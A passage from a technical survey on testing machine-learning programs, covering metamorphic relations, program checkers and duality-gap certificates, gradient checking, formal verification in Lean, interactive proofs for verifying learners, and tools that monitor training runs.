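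Saha and Kanewala report as a finding that the relations caught a smaller share of faults as the number of faults grew. But the number of faults shouldn't affect the share if each set is a random sample. The relations caught 43.6% of 100 random faults from one tool and 35.1% of 100 from the other. If the second tool's 100 faults account for about 35 of the 105 caught in total, the first tool's 609 account for about 70, or 11.5%. A random hundred from those 609 would then have included about 12 that the relations catch, not 43. Something other than the number of faults must have changed between the experiments, and until somebody finds out what, neither 79% nor 14.8% is a safe guide to the share the relations would catch in another program.

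The study does rule out the size of the training data as an explanation, because varying it from 30 to 200 rows made almost no difference.

Saha and Kanewala plan to write relations based on the properties of particular algorithms, which they expect to work better than relations that suit every classifier. Such a relation would help test the botanist's program. If all three neighbours agree, adding one plant with a different label cannot change the answer of a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier, because the other two neighbours outvote it. The nearest neighbours of a 7.1-centimetre leaf are the leaves of 7, 8 and 6 centimetres, which all belong to species B. If the tester adds a plant of species A with 7.1-centimetre leaves, the correct program still answers B. The program with K set to 1 by mistake switches to A, which exposes the fault that all six general relations missed.

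### Image classifiers

Dwarakanath and colleagues derived relations for two programs that classify images. The first uses a support vector machine from scikit-learn to recognise handwritten digits, with each image given as a list of 64 numbers. With the radial basis kernel, the program compares images *a* and *b* by computing exp(−γ‖*a* − *b*‖²), where ‖*a* − *b*‖ is the distance between them and γ is a fixed setting. Adding the same constant to every number in every image leaves the distances unchanged, so the predictions and their scores must stay the same.

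With the linear kernel, the score of an image *x* is *w*·*x* + *b*, where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. Doubling the brightness of the image changes the score by *w*·*x*, and going from double to triple changes it by *w*·*x* again, so the two changes must be equal. The tester can check this on a model someone else trained.

The team also proved that the order of the training rows cannot matter, because the optimisation has the same constraints in any order. The proof applies to the exact solution, and a program that stops early, such as SVM-Light, can break the relation by design. Dwarakanath and colleagues allowed differences of up to one millionth.

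The relations caught all twelve planted faults in this program, which is less impressive than it sounds because the twelve were six faults, each tested with both kernels. All six made the program read the label from the wrong column of the data file. If the program takes a pixel for the label, reordering the pixels changes what it learns.

The second program was ResNet-32, a neural network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. Two of its relations are exact. The program first subtracts the average of an image's pixel values from each pixel, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying every pixel by a positive constant multiplies both the difference and the standard deviation by that constant. The constant cancels in the division, so the prediction must not change.

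The other two relations are only approximate. In one, the tester swaps colour channels, such as red and blue, in all training and test images. A network with its weights swapped in the same way would make the same predictions as before. But training might not reach those weights, because the network's random starting weights were not swapped and training therefore starts from a different place relative to the data. The team relied on evidence that different starting points usually lead to a similar loss. The last relation works in the same way, with rotated and mirrored images.

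For these two relations, they measured how much the loss on the test images varied between the versions of the data, and reported a fault if the standard deviation ever exceeded 9. The relations caught 8 of 16 planted faults, including one that subtracted a term from the loss instead of adding it, but missed all four faults in the file that defines the network's structure. A network with a slightly different structure still works, and it responds to exchanged colours in much the same way.

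The threshold is the weak point. The correct ResNet program reached 4.8 on the same photographs, and the team states that any threshold from 5 to 9 would have given the same result. They knew this because they had already run the faulty versions. The correct programs for two other network designs, AlexNet and VGGNet, reached only 0.3 and 0.1, so a threshold of 9 could miss very large irregularities in them. A tester with a new program would first have to measure its normal variation, even though the program might be faulty.

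The method also took a lot of computing time. Dwarakanath and colleagues used a tenth of the photographs and still needed 392 training runs, or 163 days. They had to fix the seed and avoid graphics processors, because even runs with the same seed gave different results on them.

### Replacing equality with a hypothesis test

If two runs of a correct program can differ, the tester cannot require equal outputs. One solution is to remove the randomness. A tester who can set a network's starting weights can reorder them along with the features, and the two runs then give the same outputs, apart from rounding. But this requires access to the program's internals.

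ur Rehman and Izurieta (2021), in *Statistical Metamorphic Testing of Neural Network Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, leave the randomness in and compare many runs. They train a network up to 100 times on the source data and as many times on the follow-up data, let all the networks classify the same case, and test whether the two sets of answers could come from one distribution. If that is too unlikely, they report a fault.

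In their illustration, three classes receive 3, 15 and 2 votes from the networks trained on the source data, and 3, 9 and 8 from those trained on the follow-up data. A simple majority vote finds nothing wrong, because the second class wins both times. A chi-square test compares the whole distributions:

1. If the change to the data made no difference, the best estimate of the expected votes is the average of the two sets, which is 3, 12 and 5.
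2. For each of the six counts, the tester squares its difference from the expected number and divides by the expected number. The sum is 2 × 9/12 + 2 × 9/5, or 5.1.
3. With three classes, chance alone produces a sum of 5.1 or more about 7.8% of the time.

The result counts as a violation if the tester accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm, but not if the tester accepts only 5%. The 7.8% is approximate because some of the counts are small. In such cases, ur Rehman and Izurieta use Fisher's exact test instead.

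The chi-square formula in their paper instead divides by the source votes alone, as if these were the true expected numbers, and gives 36/15 + 36/2, or 20.4. On that assumption, chance would produce a sum that large only about once in 27,000 times. But the source votes are themselves random, so a tester who used the formula as printed would report faults in many correct programs.

They planted three faults in each of three networks, two that detect attacks on computer networks and one that identifies types of cancer. Using three relations and four ways of comparing the runs, they caught eight of the nine faults. Their results tables cover only the faulty versions, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. If a tester checks three relations independently and accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm on each, a correct program will fail at least one check 27% of the time.

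The ninth fault made the cancer program predict the same class for every patient. All three relations required the prediction to stay the same, and a program that ignores its input satisfies any such relation. Relations that require the output to change are better at catching this fault. In the Weka study, two faulty nearest-neighbour programs were wrong in exactly 80% of cases on every kind of data with five equal-sized classes, which is the error rate of a program that always gives the same answer. The only relation that exposed them swaps the class names and requires the predicted name to change too.

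The difference between necessary and expected relations also remains. If the program draws all the first layer's starting weights independently from the same distribution, reordering the features is a necessary relation for the distribution of results, because the order of the features then makes no difference. Shifting all features by a constant, another of the three relations, is not a necessary one, because each step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so a shift changes the course of training. A correct program might pass the shift test with 30 runs and fail it with 3,000, because with more runs even a small difference becomes statistically significant.

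### Finding relations automatically

Someone has to think of the relations, and Murphy and Kaiser advise testers to start with what all programs in a field have in common, then look at the algorithm, the implementation and finally the input. They also check relations for individual functions, such as one that computes a standard deviation, every time the program calls them. These checks run in a separate copy of the program so that they can't affect the original. In experiments on machine learning programs, checking individual functions revealed faults that relations for the whole program had missed.

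Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, found that inexperienced testers could come up with enough relations after a little training, and that diverse relations help. But Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2022) write that choosing good relations by hand takes detailed knowledge of the program and its field.

Attempts to automate the search go back at least to Hasan's *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (2009), which looked for three of the six kinds in individual functions. A method that Duque-Torres and colleagues attribute to Kanewala and others uses the structure of a program's code to predict which relations from a fixed list apply to it. The predictor is a support vector machine, so anyone using it to test a learner would rely on a second learner to choose the test. More recent work infers relations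 from programs, but *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (2026) applies them to user interfaces rather than learners.

Another line of work helps testers choose among relations they already have. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) measures how much the code run by the source input differs from the code run by the follow-up input. Five existing methods had found 64 faults, and for 50 of them the developers' repair overlapped with the code this measure picks out. Two of the methods found 41% more faults when the measure guided the choice of test inputs than when ordinary code coverage did. None of this work was about learners, and the measure may suit them less well. The botanist's program, for example, runs essentially the same lines for any order of the rows, and the reordering exposed the fault by changing which data those lines read.

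For neural networks, the relation can be between two networks instead of two data sets. Mu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, add layers to a network in a way that should leave its output unchanged. One of their constructions takes two values *a* and *b* from inside the network and computes −(*a* + *b*)², which is never positive. A rectifier, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into 0. They multiply the new layers' output by this zero and add the product to the original network. The deep learning library then runs a larger and more unusual network, but the result must be the same as long as the new layers return finite numbers.

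Because the added part contributes nothing, the training loss and the gradients of the original weights should not change either. The tool compares both and monitors memory use and running time. On 17 networks and three frameworks (PyTorch, MindSpore and ONNX), it found 31 new faults, of which developers had confirmed 27 and fixed 11. Seven of the faults wasted memory or slowed execution, which comparing outputs alone would not have revealed.

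## The view that a learner's mathematics supplies a specification

A relation between runs only limits how their outputs may differ, so a wrong program can satisfy it, as the classifier with K set to 1 did. A tester can demand much more by starting from the problem that the program has to solve. Nobody knows the right model in advance, but the designers of many learning algorithms have written down what the model must achieve, such as the lowest possible loss on the training data. A tester can often check whether a model achieves this without already knowing the right one, just as a pupil can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in.

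### Program checkers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) makes this idea precise. It defines a program checker as a separate program that judges the tested program's output for one input. The checker may make random choices and run the tested program on other inputs. If the tested program is correct on every input, the checker must almost always pass it. If the output for this input is wrong, the checker must almost always report a fault. A pass is therefore strong evidence that this output is right, which no metamorphic relation can offer. Blum and Kannan also wanted checkers to be faster than the programs they check, so that a checker could not just solve the problem again and repeat the same mistakes.

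An older check by Rūsiņš Freivalds, for example, tests a program that multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. The checker picks a vector *r* of random zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so repeating the check with 20 independently chosen vectors misses the mistake at most one time in a million. For *n* = 1,000, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, while computing *C* by the textbook method takes a billion.

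Some answers are easier to check if the program also returns a certificate, which is extra output that supports the answer. The botanist's classifier could return the species and the three neighbours it used. The checker would go through the rows once and confirm that no other plant is closer than these. For a leaf of 7.1 centimetres, the program that skips the last row returns B, with the plants at 7, 6 and 3 as neighbours. The plant at 8 is closer than the plant at 3, so the checker reports a fault even though the predicted species is right.

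### A slope of zero

Suppose a learner fits the line *y* = *wx* to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) by minimising the sum of the squared errors:

*L*(*w*) = (*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 3)²

The slope, or gradient, of this loss is 2(*w* − 2) + 4(2*w* − 3), which simplifies to 10*w* − 16. The loss is bowl-shaped, so a weight where the slope is zero is the best one. If the program returns 1.6, the tester puts 1.6 into the formula, gets zero and knows the answer is right.

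The slope is also useful when the program stops a little early. At *w* = 1.5 it is −1, and it rises by 10 for each unit of *w*. The loss at any other weight *v* is therefore

*L*(*v*) = *L*(1.5) − (*v* − 1.5) + 5(*v* − 1.5)²

The right-hand side is smallest when *v* − 1.5 is 0.1, where it equals *L*(1.5) − 0.05. So no weight has a loss more than 0.05 below the loss at 1.5, and the tester can work this out without finding the best weight. In general, if the slope is *g* and rises at a rate of at least *m* everywhere, the excess loss is at most *g*²/(2*m*). With many weights, *g* is the length of the gradient vector.

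This check works on any data, including data with no obvious answer. If a faulty program skips the second point, it returns *w* = 2. The slope there is 4, so the bound is 16/20, or 0.8, and the tester can see that something is wrong. The learner that omitted the factor 2 from its slope but still reached 3.000 would correctly pass, because the check tests only the result.

The checker has to read the data and compute the slope with its own code. If it reused the faulty program's loop, it would read only the first point, compute a slope of zero at *w* = 2 and accept the wrong answer.

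### The duality gap

A support vector machine also has a bowl-shaped objective, but with corners, where the slope is undefined. Testers can use a different certificate. Let the labels *y*ᵢ be +1 and −1. The learner looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that minimise

*P* = ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*))

where *C* is a setting that penalises points inside the margin or on the wrong side. The certificate is a list of numbers *α*ᵢ, one per row, each between 0 and *C*, with Σ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0. Write *v* for Σ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and let *D* = Σ *α*ᵢ − ½‖*v*‖². No choice of *w* and *b* can make *P* smaller than *D*:

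1. Because *α*ᵢ lies between 0 and *C*, each penalty *C* max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*)) is at least *α*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*)).
2. Adding these up, *P* is at least ½‖*w*‖² + Σ *α*ᵢ − *w*·*v*. The terms with *b* cancel because Σ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0.
3. The smallest possible value of ½‖*w*‖² − *w*·*v* is −½‖*v*‖², so *P* is at least *D*.

The difference *P* − *D*, known as the duality gap, is therefore an upper limit on how much the model's *P* exceeds the lowest possible *P*. For the botanist's six plants, with A as −1, B as +1 and *C* = 1, the program might stop early with *α* = 0.2 for the plants at 3 and 6 centimetres and zero for the rest. Then *v* is 0.6 and *D* = 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. The program returns *w* = 0.6 and *b* = −2.7. Those two plants each miss the required margin by 0.1, so *P* = 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38 and the gap is 0.16. The lowest possible *P* is 2/9, so the actual excess is about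 0.158.

Computing the gap could have helped settle the argument about SVM-Light, which returned different models for different row orders. If a model's gap is *g*, its weights are within √(2*g*) of the best ones, so the weights of two models with gaps of at most 0.00005 can differ by at most 0.02. Any larger difference would mean that at least one gap was computed wrongly. The tester can therefore derive the tolerance from the mathematics instead of choosing it by judgement.

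### Why a zero gradient is not enough for a neural network

The loss of a neural network is usually not bowl-shaped. For example, a network with two weights that predicts *abx*, trained on the single point (1, 1), has loss (*ab* − 1)². Its slopes in *a* and *b* are 2*b*(*ab* − 1) and 2*a*(*ab* − 1). At *a* = *b* = 0 both slopes are zero, although the loss is 1 and the minimum is 0. If a programmer mistakenly started all weights at zero, training would never change them, and a check of the gradient alone would not detect the mistake.

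A saddle point is a point where the slope is zero but some path still leads downhill. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that saddle points can be an obstacle even when there are no bad local minima. The paper studies tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can still represent complicated functions. If such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum is a global one, provided that the weights are as small as possible without changing the function.

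These networks can represent parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Gradient descent cannot learn parity in a reasonable number of steps. Furman and colleagues found a half-learned solution that is an extremely flat saddle point. With *n* inputs, moving a small distance *r* away from it can lower the loss by only about a constant times *r* to the power *n*/2. For 40 inputs and a distance of 0.1, that is around 10⁻²⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away a change that small in a loss of normal size.

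A squared-error loss can never be negative, so a tester can easily tell that a network with a training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss. But a language model's loss stays well above zero because nobody can fully predict the next word, and a tester has no general way to tell how much lower it could go.

Even a perfect certificate covers only the training objective. It does not show that the model predicts well on new data, or that the objective was the right one to minimise.

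### Problems with known answers

For some problems, a very precise answer is already known. The US standards agency NIST publishes regression data sets with certified solutions, which it computed with far more digits than ordinary programs use. In one of them, *x* runs from 0 to 20 and *y* is 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + *x*⁴ + *x*⁵, so all six coefficients are exactly 1. Programs have difficulty computing them accurately because *y* goes up to 3,368,421 and small rounding errors can grow into large errors in the coefficients.

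McCullough and colleagues (2019) compared several linear regression programs. Herbold and Tunkel point out that the ground truth was an analytic solution, so the programs did not really serve as pseudo-oracles for each other, as they would in differential testing. Few learning problems outside linear regression have a solution that anyone can calculate so exactly.

A programmer can also test just the part of the learner that computes derivatives. Weyuker's 1982 paper includes a test of this kind, based on Taylor series, which programmers now call gradient checking. If *f*′ is the correct derivative of *f*, then *f*(*w* + *h*) differs from *f*(*w*) + *hf*′(*w*) by an amount that shrinks with the square of *h*. The loss (*w* − 3)² has a slope of −6 at *w* = 0, but a program that omits the factor 2 computes −3.

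| Step *h* | Actual change in loss | Error with slope −6 | Error with slope −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | −0.2975 | 0.0025 | 0.1475 |

Halving the step divides the error by four if the slope is correct, but only by about two if it is wrong. The check exposes a fault that did not show up during training. For a network with millions of weights, the tester can move all of them at once in a random direction and compare the change in loss with the change predicted from the slope. This needs only a few evaluations of the loss.

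Gradient checking does not work with very small steps, because rounding errors swamp the difference, and it can also fail where the loss has a corner. More seriously, it compares the derivative with the loss as the program computes it, so a program with the wrong loss passes if the programmer differentiated that loss correctly.

Testers can also create known answers by simulation. This method suits Bayesian learners, which start from a prior distribution (the plausible values of a parameter before seeing any data) and return a posterior distribution (the plausible values afterwards). The program is usually a sampler, which returns random draws from the posterior. In 2004 John Geweke proposed generating pairs of a parameter and a data set in two ways. In the first, the tester draws a parameter from the prior and then generates data from it. In the second, the tester alternates between using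 the sampler to draw a new parameter for the current data and generating new data from that parameter. If the sampler is correct, both procedures produce the same distribution of pairs.

Simulation-based calibration, a more recent test, uses complete runs of the sampler. The tester draws a true parameter value from the prior, generates data from it, runs the sampler on the data and records where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws. If the sampler is correct, the true value and the draws have the same distribution given the data, so every rank should be equally common over many repetitions.

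Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are a single measurement *y* with normal noise of variance 1. The correct posterior has mean *y*/2 and variance ½. A faulty sampler that uses a variance of 1 spreads its draws too widely, so the true value falls in the middle half of the draws 66% of the time instead of 50%. A hundred simulated data sets would usually be enough to detect the error.

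A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior passes this test, since the true value also came from the prior. To catch it, the tester has to rank a quantity that depends on both the parameter and the data, such as the likelihood of the data under each parameter value.

### Proving the program correct

A programmer can try to prove that the code always does what the mathematics requires, instead of checking its outputs. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, did this with Lean, a proof assistant for writing both programs and theorems about them. A small program checks every step of each proof.

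One of their examples is the derivative of log(1 + *e*ˣ). A programmer writes 1/(1 + *e*ˣ) and tries to prove it correct. Lean reduces the task to showing that 1/(1 + *e*ˣ) equals *e*ˣ/(1 + *e*ˣ). This is false, and the right-hand side is the correct derivative. A test at *x* = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both formulas give ½ there.

Their system, Certigrad, handles networks that include random steps, so it can only estimate the gradient of the average loss. The main theorem is that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the random choices equals the true gradient. The team first proved a slow, simple version correct and then proved a faster version equivalent to it. The faster version was short, but the proof still exposed two mistakes in it.

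The proof also exposed gaps in the specification. For example, the theorem holds only if each node of the network has a unique identifier and certain functions are differentiable and integrable. The team wrote a program that proves such conditions for particular networks.

Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals rather than proving them, and a single false assumption would make every proof worthless. They give the example of assuming that *x*/*x* = 1 without requiring *x* to be non-zero, from which one can prove that 0 = 1. In their first draft they deliberately left out some conditions on integrals. Restoring them added two conditions to the theorem but changed nothing in the program.

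Several kinds of error remain possible. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds. To make the system fast, the team replaced its proved matrix operations with Eigen, a library they had not verified, and connected it with unverified C++ code. The theorem also doesn't cover data preparation, so it would not have exposed the wrong conversation layout that Tran and Dang found in their training program. An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee good training either, since an estimate that is always 1,000 too high or 1,000 too low, with equal probability, is still unbiased.

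The proofs did not slow the program down much. On handwritten digits, Certigrad trained as well as TensorFlow and took 7% longer per pass through the data.

Later projects have moved some of these boundaries. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves that its system computes correct derivatives for any network built from operations whose derivative rules are correct. It also describes 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in Lean, including rounding, and proves that the core operations match a mathematical model of rounding as long as no number overflows. The proofs don't cover code for graphics processors. If that code has only been tested against the specification, the system records their agreement as an assumption.

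Running the exact model of arithmetic is slow. One stage of a search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a factor of about 80,000. George and colleagues therefore often use fast, unverified programs to generate candidate results and use Lean only to check them, much as Blum and Kannan suggested.

*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a tool that attaches a proof to each derivative instead of verifying a general program. For log(3/*x*), the tool returns −1/*x*, the condition that *x* is not zero, and a proof that Lean checks. It differentiated all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but it handles only functions of one variable.

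These theorems concern gradients, not the trained model. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) proves that an entire learning algorithm returns the right answer. L\* learns an unknown set of words, such as all words with an even number of *a*s, and represents it as a finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. The learner can ask a teacher whether a word belongs to the set. It can also propose an automaton, and the teacher must either confirm it or give a word that it classifies wrongly.

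The program always finishes, and its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one, provided the set has a finite automaton, the teacher answers consistently and every counterexample is genuine. The automaton is certain to be correct only if the teacher never confirms a wrong one. The teacher in the demonstration looks for counterexamples by trying random words, so it can miss one.

This proof is possible because the teacher knows the target. The botanist cannot request a plant with leaves of exactly 4.5 centimetres, and nobody can confirm that a proposed rule is right for every plant.

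### Recognising a model that is nearly the best

Learning theorists use a weaker guarantee for problems like the botanist's. Let *H* be a class of models, such as all rules that assign A below some cut-off and B above it. Write *L*(*h*) for the true error rate of a model *h*, and *L*(*H*) for the lowest error rate in the class. The learner must return a model with

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The cost of learning depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For the cut-off rules *d* is 1, because no cut-off can make a short leaf B and a longer one A. In general, learning takes a number of examples proportional to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε².

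Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether someone can verify this guarantee with fewer examples than learning needs. A held-out sample whose size does not depend on *d* gives a good estimate of *L*(*h*). If the tester knows that *L*(*H*) is zero, that estimate is enough. Otherwise, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor for the class.

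A learner can help by supplying evidence that no model in the class does much better. Suppose 10% of all plants are species B with leaves under 4 centimetres, and another 10% are species A with leaves over 5 centimetres. A cut-off that gets any of the short-leaved B plants right must be below 4, so it gets all the long-leaved A plants wrong. Every cut-off therefore has an error rate of at least 10%. A tester who confirms the two proportions with a small sample knows that a model with an error rate of 12% is within two percentage points of the best.

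Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made of *d* cut-offs side by side. Checking *d* pieces of evidence one at a time would take a lot of data, so the verifier tests the whole distribution of errors at once. This takes roughly √*d* examples, whereas learning takes about *d*. Their guarantee allows an error rate of up to twice the best error rate, plus ε.

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, draws on later work with Saachi Mutreja to give a version without the factor of two that uses about √*d*/ε^2.5 examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 316,000 examples when *d* is one million and ε is 0.1, compared with 100 million for learning. Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no class can be verified with fewer than about √*d*/ε² examples.

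Verifying does not always take fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which it takes about as many. Each model in the class assigns the label 0 to half of the possible inputs, and the true label is always 1. The best model is the one whose wrong half is rarest in the data, and the verifier has to learn a good deal about the distribution to recognise it.

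In another protocol, the learner may ask for the label of any input, but the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier tells the learner which inputs to ask about, including some whose labels the verifier already knows. A learner that invents answers will probably get one of these wrong. The protocol covers Fourier-sparse functions, a broad class that includes decision trees.

A verifier of this kind judges the model, regardless of how it was produced. Goldwasser and colleagues want it to reject a neural network that got stuck in a poor local minimum, even if the program did exactly what its programmers intended. A rejection would therefore not prove that the code has a fault. The verifier also needs evidence from the learner, which ordinary learning programs do not produce.

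*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur and colleagues, 2024) adds general tools and protocols for more classes of Boolean functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates verification to testing whether data come from a stated distribution. *Refereed Learning* (2025) covers how to judge an opaque model without knowing how it was trained.

Verification can take many queries when the evidence is public. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) considers verifiers that query only averages over the data and whose queries and working are public. Verification needs at least about √*d* examples, but a sample proportional to log *k* is enough to answer *k* such queries, so the number of queries must grow exponentially with √*d*.

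### Estimating the best attainable error

For linear models, a tester can sometimes estimate the best attainable result without using the learner. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) shows that about √*d* examples are enough to estimate how much of the variation in the labels the best linear function of *d* features can explain, even though finding that function takes about *d* examples.

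The simplest case shows how this is possible. Suppose the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label *y* is *β*·*x* plus noise, with total variance 1. The average of *yx* is *β*. For two different rows, the average of *y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) is therefore ‖*β*‖², which is the share of the variance that the features explain. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but *n* rows form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With 10,000 features, 3,000 rows are too few to determine the weights, but they form about 4.5 million pairs, and averaging over those pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of only around 5 or 6 percentage points.

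The programmer with the score of 91% lacked an estimate like this. If the best linear model should explain 60% of the variance and the program's model explains 40% on new data, the programmer has a reason to look for a fault, or at least for more training data. Kong and Valiant also give a version for two-class problems, which assumes a particular model of how the labels arise. Neither version shows how well a non-linear model could do.

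The calculation relied on knowing how the features vary. Kong and Valiant also have a method that doesn't need this knowledge, but the number of examples it needs gets closer to *d* as the tester demands more accuracy. Many fast learning algorithms also depend on assumptions about the data. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), the behaviour of such a learner is "completely undefined" when the data do not meet them. A bug-free program can then return a poor model without warning.

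Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing each learner with a tester that examines the data first. If the data meet the learner's distributional assumption, the tester should usually accept them. The tester may also accept other data, as long as the learner's guarantee still holds for them.

This freedom matters because no finite sample can establish that data follow an exact normal distribution. For halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, the tester only has to compare certain averages, such as the average product of a few features, with their values under a normal distribution. With *n* features, the tester and learner together take time of about *n* to the power 1/ε⁴, and a follow-up paper reduced the exponent to about 1/ε². Theorists count this as efficient for a fixed ε, but at ε = 0.1 even the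 smaller exponent is 100, which makes the method impractical for real data.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also proved that testing the assumption can take far more steps than learning. One example is monotone functions of *n* yes-or-no features, where changing a no to a yes never changes the output from 1 to 0. The learner takes about 2 to the power √*n* steps, but any tester and learner together need about 2 to the power *n*. For 100 features, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps compared with about 10³⁰.

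In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to testing whether any halfspace fits the data. For data with *n* features, testers that assume a normal distribution need only about √*n* labelled examples, but their results are meaningless if the assumption is false. Testers that make no assumption about the distribution need about *n*, no fewer than learning requires. The new tester can accept, reject or report that the data do not match the expected distribution, and an acceptance or rejection is reliable for any distribution. It needs about *n* to the power 2/3 labels, or 10,000 for a million features, but it must be able to obtain the label of any point it chooses.

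A tester limited to random examples needs at least that many labels to give the same assurance. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that this holds even when the data are known to be normal, if the features vary slightly more in some directions than in others. The test that needs only √*n* examples therefore depends on an assumption that real data would rarely meet exactly.

All these halfspace testers must accept if a halfspace fits perfectly, and must reject if every halfspace is wrong on more than a proportion ε of cases. In between, they may do either. The botanist's two species overlap in leaf length, so no cut-off fits perfectly. If the best cut-off is wrong for 3% of plants and ε is 5%, the tester may reject, although a botanist might be very happy with that cut-off.

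## The view that faults can be caught by watching training

The checks so far apply to a finished model, a single calculation or the data. A training run also leaves a record of every step. Programmers can't say in advance which model a run should produce, but they know a good deal about how a healthy run behaves.

The idea dates back to Weyuker's 1982 paper, which introduced the term "non-testable" and cites the mathematician Achi Brandt for the observation that errors in iterative programs often show up as slower convergence. For example, the learner that left the factor 2 out of its slope still reached 3.000, but after ten steps it was only at 1.95, while the correct program was at 2.68.

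The tester has to know how fast the program should converge, though. That is easy to work out here, but nobody can do it for a large neural network. Slow convergence may also come from a low learning rate rather than a fault, since leaving out the factor 2 has exactly the same effect as halving the rate.

### What a healthy run looks like

Programmers therefore look for signs that don't depend on knowing the right speed, such as the loss before training. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. An untrained network with ten equally common classes should give each a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should be near ln 10, or 2.30.

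Suppose a programmer averages a classifier's loss over its ten classes and sums it over the pictures in a batch, instead of the reverse. With 32 pictures, the initial loss is 3.2 times too large, about 7.4. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, planted this mistake in a classifier of small colour photographs. The faulty classifier still reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 89.2% for the correct version, and only their check on the initial loss raised an alarm.

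Another common check is to train on a single small batch until the network has memorised it. A network with many thousands of weights should be able to memorise a handful of pictures, even if the labels make no sense. If it can't, the programmer should suspect the gradients, the updates or the settings, since neither a hard problem nor a shortage of data would explain the failure.

A third check is that every trainable weight receives a gradient and changes. Programmers often create the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, and then replace the network's last layer to suit a new task. The optimiser still refers to the old layer's weights, so the new layer keeps its random starting values. The loss may still fall because the other layers adapt to the untrained one.

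### TheDeepChecker

Ben Braiek and Khomh built these checks and many others into TheDeepChecker, a tool for networks written with TensorFlow. Before training, it inspects the data, the starting weights and the first loss, does gradient checking, and tests whether the network can memorise one batch. It then trains on one batch while monitoring the network's internals. For example, it checks that each update changes a layer's weights by between a ten-thousandth and a tenth of their size.

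Finally, it trains on the full data to look for faults that don't show up with one batch. If a program shuffles the pictures but not their labels, every pass through the data matches the pictures with a new set of wrong labels, so the loss at the start of each pass doesn't improve.

The tool's recall on planted faults was 96.4% for coding mistakes and 83.3% for bad settings. The first figure is too high because it counts alarms rather than programs, so a program that sets off seven relevant alarms counts seven times. The tool recognised the planted coding mistake in 23 of 26 programs, or 88%. In the other three it reported only general problems, such as a slowly falling loss.

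Ben Braiek and Khomh also tested 20 real faulty programs, ten from the question site Stack Overflow and ten from the code-sharing site GitHub. TheDeepChecker raised an alarm related to the eventual repair in seven of the Stack Overflow programs and eight of the GitHub programs. Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to saved training records, did so in six of each. With so few programs, that isn't much of a difference.

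### torchtest2

A programmer who is still writing a network has no training run to watch. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, offers 18 checks that need only a PyTorch model and one batch, and usually take about a second. One replaces the first picture in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the predictions for all the other pictures stay the same.

Gwardys tested the tool on 103 models with 17 kinds of planted fault, improved it, and then repeated the test without further changes on 191 models whose designs had not been used to tune it. A fault counted as caught only if the tool flagged the faulty model and passed the healthy one.

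| Method | Planted faults caught in the 191 models |
|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% |
| The older torchtest checks | 40% |
| Memorising a single batch | 22% |
| Running one step without a crash | 0% |

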